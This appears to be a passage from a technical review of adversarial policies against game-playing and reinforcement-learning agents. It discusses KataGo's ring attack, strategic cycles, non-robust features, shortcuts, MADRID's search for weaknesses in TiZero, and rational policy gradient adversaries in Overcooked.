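KataGo, its ring-building adversary and a Go novice illustrate this. The adversary wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo. Suppose that KataGo always beats the novice and the novice always beats the adversary. The table gives φ for each pair. An agent's rating in the transitive part is its average φ across all three agents, counting a game against itself as 0.

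| | Against KataGo | Against the adversary | Against the novice | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| KataGo | 0 | −0.473 | 0.5 | 0.009 |
| Adversary | 0.473 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.009 |
| Novice | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The three ratings are almost equal, so the game is practically rock-paper-scissors within this group. If 97 more human players join and all of them lose to KataGo, its average rises to 0.485 out of a possible 0.495. KataGo still loses to the adversary as heavily as before, but those losses hardly affect its rating, so a high rank doesn't imply low exploitability.

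Self-play relies on the assumption that an agent which beats its latest opponent also beats the earlier ones. This is true in a transitive game, but in rock-paper-scissors an agent can switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without getting any better. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent that looks hopeless may be part of a cycle nobody has fully observed. For example, the adversary that beats KataGo loses to novices, so anyone who had seen only those losses would have ranked it near the bottom.

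Such cycles may be more common at some levels of play than at others. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The shape is wide in the middle and narrow at both ends. It narrows at the upper end because the best players have few styles left that counter each other.

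Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the wide part can be enormous. Each player could use the opening moves to send a code number. Both would then look up in a shared table which of them should win, and play accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle through all the code numbers. In Go, each player can send about 1,000 bits by placing stones on their own half of the board, so the game has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. They acknowledge that nobody would play like this, but the example shows how many cycles the rules allow.

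The evidence for a narrow tip is weaker and comes mostly from small games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and 3×3 Go. For each game, the researchers created about 1,000 agents by running conventional search programs with different settings and random seeds. Groups of strategies that beat one another in cycles were largest at medium skill and smaller at higher skill levels.

KataGo fits this hypothesis poorly. In the simplest version of the hypothesis, strategies form layers, and each strategy beats every strategy in the layers below. A cycle can't cross layers, so KataGo would have to be in the same layer as a novice. KataGo may be much further from perfect play than you would expect from its results against humans. The tip may also have looked narrow because none of the sampled search programs had trained to beat a particular opponent.

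If cycles are the problem, a varied population of opponents should help. In simulations with the sampled agents, small populations kept cycling, while populations above a critical size nearly always reached the best strategies. Nobody can calculate that size for a game like Go, because doing so would require searching the whole game. In Czempin and Gleave's experiments with neural networks, a varied population clearly helped in Simple Push, but in Laser Tag the benefit was costly and temporary.

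Strategies can beat one another in a cycle even when the encoding has no fault. A program that plays rock-paper-scissors can represent all three throws perfectly and still lose to the throw that beats its own. The structure of a game explains why an adversary could exist, but not why KataGo misses a capture that a beginner would see.

### Cues that an opponent can manipulate

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer an explanation of this kind for image classifiers. They define a *feature* as any number that can be computed from an image x, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f has

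usefulness = average of y · f(x)

worst-case usefulness = average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) over all permitted changes δ

A *non-robust feature* is useful on ordinary images but misleading under the worst change an attacker can make. For example, a classifier might have two cues to use. One is faint but always right, at +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. The other is strong, at +1 or −1, but right only 90% of the time. An attacker who can shift either cue by 0.2 can reverse the sign of the faint one but not the strong one. Multiplying the faint cue by ten doesn't help, because it also multiplies the attacker's shift by ten.

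| Cue | Usefulness | Worst-case usefulness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Faint, always right | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Strong, right 90% of the time | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Training for accuracy alone favours the faint cue, which an attacker can reverse completely.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real classifiers use such cues. They altered each training image slightly so that a classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled the image with that class. All the new labels looked wrong to people. Yet a new network trained only on these images did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones, so the alterations must have contained informative cues about the classes. This also explains why an alteration that fools one network often fools another, since both learned similar cues from similar data. The researchers don't claim that every adversarial example arises this way.

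In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separate these cases from *adversarial bugs*, which are blind spots peculiar to one network. They train four more copies of the attacked classifier from different random starting points and check whether the alteration changes the copies' combined output. If it doesn't, the alteration probably exploits a bug in the original. A sizeable share of the very small alterations that succeeded exploited bugs, while most larger ones manipulated shared cues. The alterations that exploited bugs were also fragile. When the researchers deliberately created alterations that wouldn't transfer, small random rotations, crops and colour changes restored the correct label for about 86% of the images, whereas ordinary alterations survived the same treatment 95% of the time.

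The blinding test showed that seeing its opponent's position helps the runner in You Shall Not Pass against a normal blocker but causes its defeats by the adversary. Retraining against both blockers still made the runner slightly worse against the normal one. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may have used features that help in normal play but are easy to manipulate.

This explanation also predicts that agents with larger inputs are easier to attack, because larger inputs contain more cues. The best support comes from Simple Push, where the attack worked only after the researchers added a channel with enough symbols. But the explanation is harder to apply to games than to pictures. Slightly altering the pixels in a picture of a panda doesn't change what the picture shows, but an opponent who lies down changes the situation, and the best action may change too.

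The ring attack fits less well. The adversary spends more than 100 moves on a large structure that people recognise as dangerous, and it doesn't need to make many faint changes. The attack could still rely on a manipulable cue, because such cues can be meaningful to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose. A closed wall of stones might be such a cue.

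### Shortcuts and unguarded formats

Wu attributes the ring attack to a shortcut KataGo learned, a procedure that omits a check but works in nearly all training positions because the check seldom matters. If so, the procedure should fail under one identifiable condition, and changing that condition should restore the right answer. Wu's tests fit this prediction, since breaking the ring often corrected KataGo's judgement while the rest of the board stayed almost the same. The two-stone gift also fits, because KataGo's network ignores which superko rule is in force.

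Adding a few examples may not make a network replace a shortcut, because it can memorise exceptions more easily than it can learn a general method. This would explain why KataGo learned to resist the known rings and then lost to new ones. The transformer has a similar weakness, which is evidence against the shortcut being specific to convolutional networks.

The main problem with this explanation is that people can propose a shortcut for almost any systematic mistake, and nobody has found such a shortcut in KataGo's activations. The evidence from the robots is even weaker, because nobody has identified which detail of the adversary's posture makes the runner fall.

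A badly chosen format is the explanation with the clearest predictions. Every program that uses the format should fail on the same inputs, however much it trains, and a new format should stop the failures immediately. The tic-tac-toe crashes fit these predictions, because any program that stored the board as an expanding array would have run out of memory. The poker programs fit too, because a strategy that receives a bet of 0.74 times the pot as 0.5 can't learn to treat the two bet sizes differently. But KataGo's input includes the superko rule, so a bad format can't explain why it gives away two stones.

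### Where the explanations disagree

Comparing the victim's network with a hypothetical lookup table that has a separate entry for every input helps separate the explanations. As in Lu and colleagues' proof, what the table learns in one situation doesn't affect any other, so it can't mistake one situation for another because of a shared cue or shortcut. It would still have untrained entries, lose to strategies that counter its own, and suffer from a bad input format.

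| Explanation | Would a lookup table have the same problem? | What should help | Case that fits | Case that resists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of opponent | Yes | Training on the missing situations | KataGo's early passes | Robots that beat random opponents |
| Cycles | Yes | A varied population of opponents | KataGo, its adversary and a novice | Population training in Laser Tag |
| Manipulable cues | No | Hiding the cue or training against its misuse | The runner that falls over | Ring attacks |
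| Shortcut | No | Enough exceptions to make a general method worth learning | Rings and the two-stone gift | The runner that falls over |
| Unguarded format | Yes | A new format | Distant tic-tac-toe moves and misread bets | The two-stone gift |

Researchers could compare a network with a lookup table in small games, though a table is impossible for Go or a simulated robot. If an adversary beats the network but does much worse against a fully trained table, the network's generalisation is probably responsible for the weakness.

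### What a defeat proves

Any policy short of equilibrium play can be exploited, so losing to a specially trained adversary doesn't by itself show that the victim's representation is faulty. The victim may represent the situation correctly but respond badly, or its usual strategy may have a counter. Four other kinds of evidence can help distinguish between these explanations.

| Evidence | What it makes unlikely | What remains uncertain |
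|---|---|---|
| The victim wins when it can't see the adversary | The adversary won by physically obstructing it | How the network misuses what it sees |
| Random and motionless opponents lose | Any unfamiliar opponent would have won | Whether the adversary confuses the victim or just plays better |
| The victim's activations differ from those in normal play | The network processed the situation as a familiar one | Whether the unusual activations caused the mistake |
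| The exploit works on separately trained systems | The cause is an accident of one network's weights | Whether the data, the design or the game is responsible |

Each kind of evidence is weak alone. For example, random opponents also produced unusual activations in the robots but seldom beat them. An exploit can transfer simply because several agents have adopted the same poor strategy. The case is stronger when the results agree, as those from blinding, activations and random opponents do for the runner.

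KataGo could have saved its ring with a move that a beginner might find, so a hopeless position doesn't explain its loss.

### Comparing players from the same position

Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, turned this comparison into an automatic search called MADRID. They looked for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that had trained for 45 days to play simulated football with eleven players on each side. MADRID doesn't train a new opponent. It searches for starting positions from which another player does better than TiZero:

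estimated regret = V(reference player, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V is the average result for the first-named side against the second, where a goal for that side counts as 1, a goal against it as −1, and no goal as 0. Both terms use the same starting position and opponent, so if a position is lost for everyone, the two results are equally bad and the regret is zero. The 51 reference players were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and the game's three built-in bots.

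The search divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position. For each cell and reference player, it keeps the starting position with the highest regret found so far. It then repeatedly picks a saved position, moves the ball and players slightly at random, and saves the new version if it has higher regret than the current entry. Each trial lasts 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match.

TiZero was stronger than the reference players from random starting positions, but in about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker player did better. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. It also sprinted constantly and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so a player who walked slowly with the ball could get past three defenders.

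The own goals may come from misreading the situation, but the slow dribbler seems to exploit a poor defensive habit. MADRID finds both kinds of weakness without distinguishing them. It can place players where they would never be in a real match, so some of its positions may matter little in practice. It also keeps the highest of many average regrets, each taken over only four trials, so some of the regret is probably luck.

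*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of search to both sides of a contest. The method picks new opponents that change how the existing players rank, on the assumption that such opponents pose new challenges. In Pong and two pursuit games, selecting by tournament results produced stronger and more varied strategies than the earlier method of selecting by behaviour.

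### Weakness or sabotage?

In cooperative games, a low score is even less informative, because an adversary can ruin the result for everyone. Suppose two partners meet in a corridor. They score 1 if both keep left or both keep right, 0 if they collide, and −1 if one of them lies down and blocks the way. An adversary rewarded only for the victim's failure will lie down whatever the victim does, so the victim can learn nothing from it.

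The rational policy gradient method of November 2025 rules this out by requiring the adversary to play a best response to some possible partner, which lying down never is. The adversary can still keep right against a victim that always keeps left, because keeping right is the best choice with a partner who keeps right. The victim's failure to adapt is a genuine weakness. A victim that chooses a side at random averages ½ against any permitted adversary.

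To enforce the restriction, *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* gives each adversary a practice partner called a *manipulator*. The adversary learns only to score well with this partner. The manipulator calculates how its actions change the adversary's next learning step, and acts so that what the adversary learns will harm the victim. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

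The method was tested in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes in a small kitchen. One victim scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the adversary. The victim's strategy depended on both cooks moving clockwise around the kitchen, but the adversary moved anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way. In the same kitchen, an earlier method for training diverse partners had produced agents that scored 240 with their usual partners and 1.25 with others. These agents had learned to stand in front of the plate dispenser, which made their strategies only seem incompatible. With the restriction in place, agents from different pairs also scored 240 together.

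Even a restricted attack can miss a weakness. In another game, partners earned up to about 1 point by collecting coins of the same colour without seeing each other. An unrestricted adversary reduced every victim's score to zero by collecting nothing. The basic restricted adversary did almost no damage to a victim trained by self-play, which still scored 0.96. A second version, which also had to perform well with another partner, much as MADRID compares TiZero with a reference player, reduced the same victim's score to 0.16.

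The restriction removes sabotage but doesn't show whether an agent misread its inputs. The clockwise cook may have encoded its partner's position accurately and still not have learned how to respond to a partner coming the other way.
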